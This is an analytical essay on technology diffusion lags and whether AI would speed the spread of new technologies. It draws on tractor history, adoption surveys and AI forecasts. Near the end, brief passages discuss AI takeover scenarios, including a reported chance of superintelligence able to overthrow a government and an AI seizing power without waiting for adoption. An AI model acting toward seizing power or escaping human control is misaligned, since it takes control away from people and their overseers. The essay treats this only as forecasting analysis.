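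The speed of adoption also depends on economic conditions. Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, followed 26 production technologies in Britain and the United States, from tunnel kilns to CT scanners. When GDP per person was 1% above its trend, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grew about 3.7 percentage points a year faster. For a technology with a *k* of 0.22, a boom of that size that lasted throughout would shorten the 20 years to about 17. In 2009, during the recession, three internet technologies spread among British firms at about a quarter of their average speed.

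### Why people wait

Several causes of slow adoption can produce the same S-shape, and AI would affect each of them differently.

Adoption may be slow because people haven't heard of the technology. If they learn about it from people who already use it, it spreads like an infection, slowly at first because few people can pass on the news and slowly at the end because few remain to hear it. AI could remove much of this delay by telling each household or firm about products that suit it. People would still have to believe the advice, and they might doubt it if it came from the seller's AI.

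Users also differ in how much they gain. Suppose a machine costs $600 a year to own and saves $4 an acre. It pays for itself on farms larger than 150 acres. If the cost falls to $400, it pays for itself on farms larger than 100 acres. If most farms are medium-sized, adoption will follow an S-curve as the cost steadily falls, even when every farmer knows all about the machine. AI could speed up adoption by making the machine cheaper or designing a smaller one, but better advertising would make little difference.

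Waiting for a better or cheaper version can also be sensible. Suppose a $1,000 machine would save its buyer $150 a year, but next year it will cost only $800. The buyer gains $50 by waiting. If AI did the engineering and next year's price were $500, the buyer would gain $350. Faster improvement can therefore delay a purchase in the short run, although it would also bring the price down sooner to a level worth paying.

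Economists have proposed other causes of slow adoption, including the time it takes to learn a new method and opposition from groups that would lose by it. Some technologies also face a coordination problem, in which nobody wants to switch until others do. AI could teach the method and draft an agreement for everyone to switch together, but the parties would still have to sign it.

### Why farmers kept their horses

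American farmers were slow to replace horses with tractors, for sensible reasons that are easily mistaken for ignorance or stubbornness. They had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Tractors spread fastest in the 1940s and 1950s, when their inflation-adjusted price was about the same as in the 1920s, so many researchers concluded that farmers had waited too long. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that in the Corn Belt in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not.

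Manuelli and Seshadri tested this conclusion with a model in which nothing obstructs adoption. Its farmers know everything they need to, can rent any machine or animal, and choose the most profitable combination each year. When the model used the actual prices, wages, interest rates and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960, its farmers adopted tractors about as slowly as real farmers did.

One reason was that early tractors were much worse than later ones. By Manuelli and Seshadri's index, the quality of the average tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. When they held quality at its 1910 level, their model predicted far fewer tractors than farmers actually used.

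Low wages also slowed the switch from horses to tractors, because farming with horses took more labour. Farm wages barely changed before 1930, fell by half by 1934 and doubled during the 1940s. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s.

The model's success is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960. The test is how well it follows the path between those years, and it makes horses disappear much faster after 1940 than they did. Some farmers surely lacked credit or information, but the model shows that slow adoption alone is not evidence of such obstacles.

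Early tractors were also useful for fewer jobs, as Daniel Gross (2017) found in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*. Nearly all the tractors that the main manufacturers built between 1917 and 1928 had wheels a fixed distance apart, which made them poorly suited to weeding between rows of growing corn. A corn farmer who didn't buy one may have been waiting for a tractor that could do the work.

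Part of the historical delay in adoption was a delay in engineering. If AI had designed the 1950 tractor in 1920, and factories could have built it, many farmers would have had no reason to wait. An AI that only did research would have helped them much less.

Cheap AI labour could slow the adoption of some new technologies by keeping old methods profitable, just as low wages kept horses profitable. An insurance company whose AI clerks can process paper forms for pennies has less reason to replace the forms, though it would already have gained from the cheaper labour.

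### Adoption as skilled work

Once someone decides to adopt a technology, people have to adapt it, install it and make it work. Anzoategui and colleagues include this work in a model of the whole economy, which they built to explain why productivity grew so slowly after the 2008 financial crisis. In their model, researchers create new technologies, and other skilled workers turn them into something producers can use. Each quarter, the chance that a waiting technology becomes usable is:

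*λ* = *κ* × (*Z* × *L*)^*ρ*

Here *L* is the skilled labour spent on each waiting technology, *Z* is the total stock of technologies, and *κ* is a constant. The exponent *ρ*, which the economists set at 0.925, determines how much adding labour helps. They set *λ* at 5%, so a technology waits an average of 1/*λ* = 20 quarters, or five years.

With these values, doubling the labour spent on each technology multiplies *λ* by about 1.9 and cuts the average wait from five years to 2.6. Ten times as much labour cuts the wait to about seven months. AI could therefore have a large effect in this model without making any discoveries, if it could do the adopters' work.

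If AI did only the research, it could make the wait longer. If ten times as many technologies were waiting for the same number of adopters, each technology would receive a tenth of the labour, and the average wait would rise to about 42 years if nothing else changed. The model limits this rise by assuming that adoption becomes easier as the stock of technologies grows. Anzoategui and colleagues included that assumption to give the model steady long-run growth, and it may not hold during a sudden flood of AI discoveries. But researchers whose jobs AI had taken could become adopters.

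These numbers are only illustrations. Anzoategui and colleagues chose *ρ* so that the model would give a realistic level of research spending, since nobody has good data on spending on adoption. The formula also sets no minimum adoption time beyond one quarter, so enough labour can remove almost any wait. The model counts a technology as adopted once one producer can use it, which leaves out the time customers take to decide.

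Companies do pay for help with adopting AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes OpenAI engineers who help customers use the company's models. These engineers have worked with the tractor manufacturer John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about spraying pesticides. If AI could do the engineers' job, it could offer the same help to many more farms.

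### AI as a new employee

Byrnes and Patel think an AI able to do people's jobs would handle most of its own adoption. It would find out what employers need and learn the job, or start and run a company, as skilled immigrants do in Byrnes's comparison.

The comparison between AI and immigrant workers works best for jobs that an employer can hand to a newcomer without changing anything else. It works less well where the law restricts who may do the job. A surgeon from abroad may need a new licence before operating, however skilled they are, and patients can hold the surgeon responsible for a mistake. Immigrants also arrive gradually, whereas a company could start a million copies of an AI in a day, and employers might not have a million useful tasks ready for them.

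Patel thinks such an AI would be easier to take on than a new employee, partly because it could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes and pick up what the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also risky, because an employer can't easily tell beforehand who will be good at the job. An employer who was happy with one copy of an AI could start another.

Patel uses this argument to explain why AI had not spread further by December 2025. Office workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel argues that companies would gladly spend trillions on AI that could replace them. Because they were spending far less, Patel concludes that AI still lacked important abilities, and dismisses talk of slow diffusion as "cope".

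Patel thought the main ability AI lacked was learning on the job. A biologist told him that part of her work was looking at slides and judging whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and has hundreds of other small tasks. People are valuable because they can learn each task from a few comments, without anyone building a training programme for it.

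If Patel is right, the slow uptake of current AI is weak evidence of how long better AI would take to spread, because most of the delay would disappear once AI could learn like an employee. But his argument assumes that employers respond quickly to a good opportunity, and the owners in Sialkot did not.

### Barriers outside the AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption even if AI keeps improving quickly. They explain in their guide that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design.

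Adopting AI takes time both because people must learn to use it and because organisations and laws must change. People's habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while changes that need many parties to agree are much harder to forecast. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the cost of delaying its replacement is obvious.

They also think AI will often speed up the wrong part of a job, because earlier technologies have already made the easy parts faster. In competitive fields such as law, the time saved may not benefit society. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit to file twice as many arguments, the judge has more to read and the case may take longer.

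One of their own examples suggests that some of these barriers are easier to remove than they imply. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. The company then released GPT-5, which switched to longer thinking automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything new.

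Narayanan and Kapoor would call this an improvement in the product rather than in the model's abilities. That distinction matters if AI automates only research, but much less if AI also designs the products, connects them to a company's records and trains the staff. Much of what they describe as learning and organisational change is work of this kind. In air traffic control, AI could write the new software and plan how to switch systems without stopping flights, but governments would still have to agree to pay for it and accept the risk.

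When Kapoor and colleagues restated the position in November 2026, they still expected human and organisational change to set the pace. But they also called advanced AI transformative, expected its abilities to keep improving quickly, and announced a research organisation to study how quickly AI spreads and what holds it back. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI could repeatedly improve itself.

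Patel's view and Narayanan and Kapoor's both imply that companies will be slow to adopt today's AI, so slow adoption can't show which is right. They differ on an AI that could learn a job as well as a new employee does. Patel would expect companies to adopt it very quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect many of them to need years to change their procedures, contracts and legal responsibilities first.

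### Bold adopters and slow institutions

The AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to the most cautious users. It argues that the boldest adopters will set the pace and that a few powerful users could matter more than everyone else. It also points out that people can use a chatbot without waiting for their employer to adopt one. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis predictor while its doctors are already asking ChatGPT about their patients.

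The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The studies asked different doctors different questions, so the share of doctors using AI for any particular purpose could be far from either figure. Both show that doctors began using AI before their hospitals had reorganised around it.

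Individuals can adopt AI on their own only for tasks they control. A doctor can ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan, but can't alone change how the hospital admits patients or who may prescribe a drug. The larger gains come from reorganising work, as with rearranging an electrified factory, and that requires the institution's agreement.

Bold firms that adopt AI might still transform an industry even if their competitors don't adopt it. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argues that self-improving AI won't make companies adopt it at an ever faster rate. The post agrees that old institutions are slow but raises the possibility that firms that use AI well might drive them out of business. If so, counting the workers or firms that use AI would understate how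 much of the economy had changed, because the adopters would have a larger share of the market.

The logistic curve can describe this process too. Suppose firms that use AI well start with 10% of a market and no other firm ever learns to, so AI use spreads only as customers switch to those firms. If the ratio of their sales to everyone else's grows by 25% a year, their share follows the curve with a *k* of about 0.22 and reaches 90% in about 20 years. If the ratio doubles every year, *k* is about 0.69 and the same change takes just over six years.

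This works only where customers can change suppliers and new firms can expand. The blog post describes an individual who used Claude to make better charts than New Zealand's official statistics agency has published, but the agency will still run the census. Air traffic control has no competitors either, and a hospital may be the only one within fifty miles.

### How much people use AI

Surveys show that many more people have tried AI than use it for a large part of their work. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports that 75% of American adults have used generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier, and that 30% use it every day. The study comes from a trade association for technology companies, but other surveys also find widespread use. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative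 AI in August 2026.

Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. If this growth followed a logistic curve that ended with everyone using AI that often, *k* would be about 2, and the share would go from 10% to 90% in only about two years. But two surveys are too few to support such a forecast, and some people may never want to use AI every day.

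Use at work has grown less steadily. The table compares the latest results from the Harvard tracker with earlier ones reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026).

| Measure | November 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed people who use generative AI for work | 40.7% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Share of all work hours spent using it | – | 6.3% | 5.3% |
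| Work time saved, as a share of all work hours | – | 2.2% | 2.1% |

For the average worker, including those who don't use AI, the August figures come to about two hours of use and 50 minutes saved in a 40-hour week. The fall since May may be due to chance differences between surveys or to the summer holidays. Even so, the share of people using AI for work was no higher in August than nine months earlier, although the models had improved a great deal.

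Other surveys found similar results. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study by Gallup and two partners in which 28% of American employees used AI at least weekly. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time writing and searching for information, but most see no change in how much they collaborate. For most of these people, AI seems to have made some tasks faster without changing how the work is organised.

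A small group of workers saves far more time with AI than the average. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026 and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly, while the 9% who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of the time saved. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority.

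### What nobody has counted

These surveys measure people's use of AI, so they can miss work that a company has handed over to AI completely. Suppose a clerk spends ten hours a week processing invoices with an AI's help. If the company then has AI process every invoice alone, the clerk's hours of AI use fall by ten, even though AI is doing more of the work. A fall in hours of use could mean that people have lost interest in AI or that AI now does the work without them.

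Employment figures are an indirect check on how much work companies have handed to AI, since those that hand over a lot should eventually need fewer people to do it. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to reduce employment by only 0.7% over the next three. The survey ended in January 2026, before the latest models, and a growing firm can hand over work without cutting jobs. Even so, complete handover was probably still rare then.

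### What the figures say about the dispute

The figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that having access to AI, or trying it, is very different from using it for much of one's work. They are weaker evidence about why workers use AI lightly. Companies might not have reorganised, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or AI might still be unable to do most of a worker's job, as Patel would expect.

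Anyone can buy access to roughly the same models, yet a few workers save a full day each week while most save almost nothing. Some of that gap must come from differences between jobs, since a programmer can hand over more to a chatbot than a nurse can. But *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which use was common across many professions but shallow within them, and depended heavily on each worker's willingness to learn. That suggests a barrier outside the AI, though a patient AI tutor or a product that is easier to learn could lower it.

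The AI Futures Project can point to the 9% as its bold adopters, but the surveys don't show whether these people are changing the organisations around them. If an accountant finishes a report a day early but the client still reads it at the usual monthly meeting, the client gets the result no sooner. The group also expected use to keep rising from 2025 levels. Near-daily use did rise, but the share of people using AI for work stayed flat between November 2025 and August 2026.

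A better test would follow companies in the same industry as they adopted an AI that could do a whole job unaided. If most of them handed the job to the AI within months, Patel's comparison with hiring would look right. If they took years despite seeing it work elsewhere, the main barriers would have to be in the companies or the rules they follow.

### Adopting AI and adopting everything else

Even very fast uptake of AI would not show that AI makes other technologies spread faster. According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. But anyone with a computer or phone can start using a chatbot within minutes, often for free, and stop the next day. Someone who wants a heat pump has to spend thousands of dollars, find an installer and live with the result for years. Chatbots spread quickly largely because they are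 cheap, quick to start using and easy to drop, and those advantages don't carry over to heat pumps.

Whether AI would speed up the spread of heat pumps depends on why people are waiting. Suppose an installer spends 40 hours on each heat pump, including 12 on surveys, quotes and paperwork. If AI did those 12 hours, the installer could fit about 43% more heat pumps in the same time. Sales could rise by that much if a shortage of installers was the only thing holding them back. If households were waiting for a cheaper model, installers would have more free time but sales would not rise.

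AI could also help by explaining heat pumps to people who have never considered one. Most American adults already use AI, so this may be happening now. But a well-informed assistant might also tell a household to wait because a much better model is due next year.

Researchers could look for such effects by comparing regions where installers use AI heavily with similar regions where they don't, and measuring how quickly the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows in each. They would have to allow for the possibility that installers in fast-growing markets are also quicker to try AI. Surveys of chatbot use can't replace this comparison, because they don't record whether anyone bought a heat pump sooner.

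## Which milestones the objection still applies to

The strength of the lag objection depends on how much slow work remains after a milestone. Forecasts of "automated science" or "AGI" can mean that AI automates only research or that it also does the work of putting discoveries to use. A heat pump installer would notice little change if AI automated only chemistry and physics, but a great deal if it could also write the quotes, run the warehouse and fit the pumps.

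### What each definition leaves out

The table compares six milestones, starting with the narrowest.

| Milestone | What AI can do by then | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Design, train and test better AI | Research in other fields, and every later stage |
| Automated science | Invention in any field | Engineering, scale-up, regulation, complementary investment and adoption |
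| PASTA | Invention, engineering and the design of production | Building and running plants, regulation, most complementary investment, and adoption |
| Most economically valuable work | Most of the paid work at every stage | Time floors, some human work, and the decisions of officials, owners and customers |
| Self-sufficient AI | Everything needed to make and run more AI | Regulation and adoption of products for people |
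| Transformative AI | Whatever it takes to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Nothing, because the impact is the milestone |

The objection applies in full to milestones that cover only science. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the Nobel Turing Challenge, a proposal to build AI that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. An AI could do that before anyone had turned one of its discoveries into a product.

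PASTA is wider because it includes technological advancement. Karnofsky's examples, such as drawing up blueprints and designing manufacturing processes, are all work on a computer, so the definition clearly includes engineering but not building a factory. In the imaginary 36-year example, making invention and engineering ten times faster still left a lag of 19.8 years. The objection therefore still applies to more than half of the lag under PASTA, at least for technologies that need factories, permits and willing customers.

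The definition of PASTA also doesn't require science to speed up by any particular amount. An AI that did all the work of today's researchers at the same speed and cost would qualify. Karnofsky expects a much larger effect because people could copy the system, but that prediction isn't part of the definition.

OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", covers the work of builders and salespeople as well as scientists. How much lag remains after the milestone depends on whether the systems could do this work or are already doing it. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that outperforming people at their jobs is a fact about the state of the world, which nobody can establish by testing an AI in a laboratory. If the definition requires AI to be doing the work already, much of the adoption has to happen before the milestone.

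Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposes a milestone that also depends on physical equipment. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee) discusses this as a thought experiment about whether the AI population could keep growing if every human died. It would need power stations, chip factories and enough robots to maintain them, so a good deal of scale-up would have to come first. But a world without people would have no regulators or customers to wait for, so AI could reach this milestone while a new medicine still needed a year-long trial.

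### Wider milestones arrive later

A forecaster can shorten the lag by choosing a broader milestone, but that milestone will usually arrive later, so the predicted date of the economic effects may not change. For example, someone who expects large economic effects in 2045 might predict automated science in 2030 and a lag of 15 years, or AI that can do most paid work in 2038 and a lag of seven years.

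The narrower milestone gives people more warning, but the wait for its impact is longer and less certain. Transformative AI has no lag because it is defined by its impact. As *AGI is not a milestone* points out, people can only tell in retrospect whether a system has met such a definition. A government that waited for transformative AI before preparing would therefore be too late.

Forecasters can seem to disagree when they are only predicting different milestones. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an ability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

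The gap between milestones is harder to measure by comparing forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Respondents were asked to consider feasibility rather than adoption for both milestones, although Sarma and colleagues say the later one also requires economic deployment. Much of the 69-year gap probably comes from asking about tasks in one question and whole occupations in the other, so it shouldn't be added to anyone's forecast as a lag.

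### When AI takes over partway through

Adding a fixed historical lag to the date of automated science assumes that AI will never learn to do the work that follows. Suppose AI automates science in year 0 and makes a discovery that needs 20 years of later work at human speed. With a fixed lag, the impact comes in year 20. But if AI begins to do the later work in year 5, three times as fast as people, the remaining 15 years of work take five years, and the impact comes in year 10.

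More generally, suppose the later work takes *L* years at human speed and AI takes it over in year *t*, working *s* times as fast:

*year of impact* = *t* + (*L* − *t*) / *s*

The table shows the year of impact when *L* is 20.

| Year when AI takes over the later work | Three times human speed | Ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
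| 15 | 16.7 | 15.5 |

If AI works at ten times human speed, the impact always comes within two years of AI taking over engineering and adoption. A forecaster who expects AI to work that fast should therefore try to predict when it will be able to do that work, because the date when science is automated will hardly matter.

This example assumes that all the later work can be sped up. If half of the remaining 15 years could not be shortened, AI would need 2.5 years for the other half, and the impact would come in year 15. That is five years earlier than a fixed lag implies, but closer to year 20 than to year 5.

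The handover would also bring many discoveries into use at nearly the same time. A discovery made in year 5 would still need all 20 years of work, which AI would do in 6.7 years, finishing in year 11.7. Five years of AI discoveries would therefore come into use within 20 months, if factories and regulators could handle them.

Older discoveries would come into use first. A discovery that people had made ten years before AI automated science would have five years of work left at that point, so it would come into use in year 6.7 instead of year 10. The first visible acceleration would come from human science, and an observer might wrongly credit it to discoveries made by AI.

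### Whether research or other work comes first

The example assumes that AI automates science before it can do the later work. In an essay for Epoch AI, the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect nearly the reverse. They looked at 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that pure reasoning was enough for only six of them, and for one of the five most important. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies.

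They argue that an AI able to do all of that could already do a large share of ordinary jobs. If so, the handover in the example would come by year 0, and 20 years of later work would take 6.7 years at three times human speed. Their argument weakens the lag objection to a milestone that requires AI to do *all* of science, because that milestone would arrive late. It does not weaken the objection to an AI that does only the reasoning.

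Erdil and Barnett also argue that automating research would add less to output than automating everything else. They combine official statistics with Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates to calculate how much research contributed to US growth from 1988 to 2022. Private and public research each added about 0.2 percentage points a year, together roughly a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in output per hour. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more equipment. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so broad automation has far more work to replace.

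They accept that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which is a lot for an economy that usually grows by about 2%.

The figure of one-fifth may be too low. When a factory buys a better machine, statisticians can count much of the gain as investment, even though the machine could not have existed without earlier research. Epoch AI's essay grants that the data may understate the effects of research but doubts that research explains most productivity growth, since productivity varies between places and periods for many other reasons.

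*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) uses a growth model in which AI can work in both production and research. It compares an economy where AI only assists people with one where AI agents can replace them. From 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grows faster by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. The advantage reaches 25 points or more by 2045 when agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, and it is much smaller when they make up less.

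This result doesn't show that automated research matters most, because agents in the model also produce goods, and an economy with enough of them to staff its laboratories has plenty for its factories too. The model also assumes that deployment has no major transition costs, so it can't show how long the benefits would take to arrive.

There are also reasons to expect AI research to be automated early, whatever happens in medicine. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them would save a lot of money, and their employers know the work well. Few laws restrict who may do it. A researcher, unlike a surgeon, can also fail many times and still succeed with one good idea.

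Events since Erdil and Barnett wrote give this reply some support. Patel (2026) observes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't work as his video editor. AI has reached the top of one research field before it could do a fairly ordinary job. However, mathematics involves none of the laboratory work that led Erdil and Barnett to expect research to be automated late.

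Their growth figures concern output, but a discovery can matter in other ways. A cancer cure would be worth far more to patients than its effect on GDP. The trials would still take time, though, so the lag objection remains strong for health even if research turns out to be AI's most valuable use. Research on weapons or computer chips could change the balance of power between countries without first making any of them much richer.

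### Impact without wide adoption

Some effects of AI might not depend on widespread adoption. The AI Futures Project bases most of its case for AI's importance on its use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already know how to use AI and face few rules about using it in their own research. The project expects them to reach very advanced AI this way, then use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. It concedes that AI will affect industry more slowly where it needs robots or rebuilt factories.

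For governments and armed forces, its evidence mainly shows that they have access to AI. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and US Defense Department contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Neither figure shows that AI has changed what a government or an army can do.

Nuclear physics shows how much the lag can depend on the kind of impact. Nuclear power took 39 years from prototype to widespread use, by the measure of Gross and colleagues. The United States used an atomic bomb in war three weeks after the first test, and less than seven years after chemists in Berlin discovered fission. Scaling up still took time because the bomb required enormous factories, but the government was the only customer and didn't have to persuade households or wait for old equipment to wear out.

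*AGI is not a milestone* rejects nuclear weapons as a model for AGI. A nuclear explosion is obvious and the bomb affected the war immediately, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate effect. They distinguish an AI's capability to solve a given task from its power to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to give it. A very capable AI could remain a tool under human supervision, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial incentives and regulation to keep it that way.

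They also doubt that a country would gain much by building AGI a few months before its rivals, because knowledge of how to build it would spread. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it.

The distinction between capability and power is most persuasive where AI needs many people's consent, as it would to run a hospital or a national grid. It is less reassuring inside an AI company, because the company decides what its own system may do there and could agree in one meeting to let AI run the next round of experiments. Ding's argument is also less reassuring about cyberattacks, because it concerns national strength over decades and a cyberattack could do its damage in an afternoon.

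Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improving AI could cause some sudden effects even if most of the economy adopted it slowly. They therefore recommend early warning systems for self-improvement, although they don't think any definition of AGI would provide such a warning.

The most alarming forecasts depend on this kind of impact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Evidence about electric motors and tractors is barely relevant to this forecast, because an AI trying to seize power would not wait for customers to adopt it. Critics can still object on other grounds, arguing that such a system won't exist so soon or that people could control it.

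Karnofsky thinks PASTA could lead to devastating biological weapons or robot armies as well as rapid progress. A robot army would need factories, so scale-up delays would apply to it. A biological weapon would need much less equipment and no regulator's approval, so the usual lags offer less protection against it.

### Forecasts of the gap

In November 2026, several forecasters predicted when AI would automate AI research and when it would surpass people much more widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects the two dates to be close together. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosts Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

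| Forecaster | Automated AI research | Wider abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Within a couple of years, possibly months | Equal to the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | More than a 50% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029 |
| Erdil | No date given | About a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |

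Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He expects automated AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting systems to be good at far more than research. If he is right, automated AI research is an exception to the rule that narrow milestones have long lags, because although it covers only one field, that field produces an AI that can do the later work.

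There is already evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. These figures suggest that the first milestone is approaching, but they are much weaker evidence of how soon the second would follow.

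Erdil doubts that better software alone can take AI so far because, as the Epoch AI essay explains, AI research needs computing power as well as ideas. If ideas can replace computing power only about as easily as machines replace workers in American manufacturing, a software-based explosion would end before AI became ten times as efficient. Companies would then have to make more chips, and AI could speed up production only by spreading through the industries in the chip supply chain.

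Patel and Erdil both imply a short gap between automated research and wide automation, but for opposite reasons. Patel thinks automated AI research will quickly produce AI that can do everything else. Erdil, if he still holds the view in his essay with Barnett, thinks AI will do most other jobs before it can do all of research. The lag objection is strongest against a third view, that AI will automate research soon but remain poor at ordinary work for many years. If the work that follows a discovery would take people 20 years, and AI does it three times as fast once the gap ends, the impact comes in year 7.3 with a one-year gap and in year 13.3 with a ten-year gap.

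These dates are all for what AI will be able to do, so someone could accept every date Patel gives and still expect hospitals to need years to reorganise. The objection applies less to Cotra's milestone, because AI could not become self-sufficient without robots and factories. In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficiency was plausibly five to ten years away, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee told Cotra it might never happen.

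The length of the gap may become clearer soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil predicts that AI that year will be able to win any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI matched the best AI researchers but still couldn't do an ordinary office job two years later, Patel's explanation of the short gap would look wrong, and a long lag after automated research would become much more plausible.
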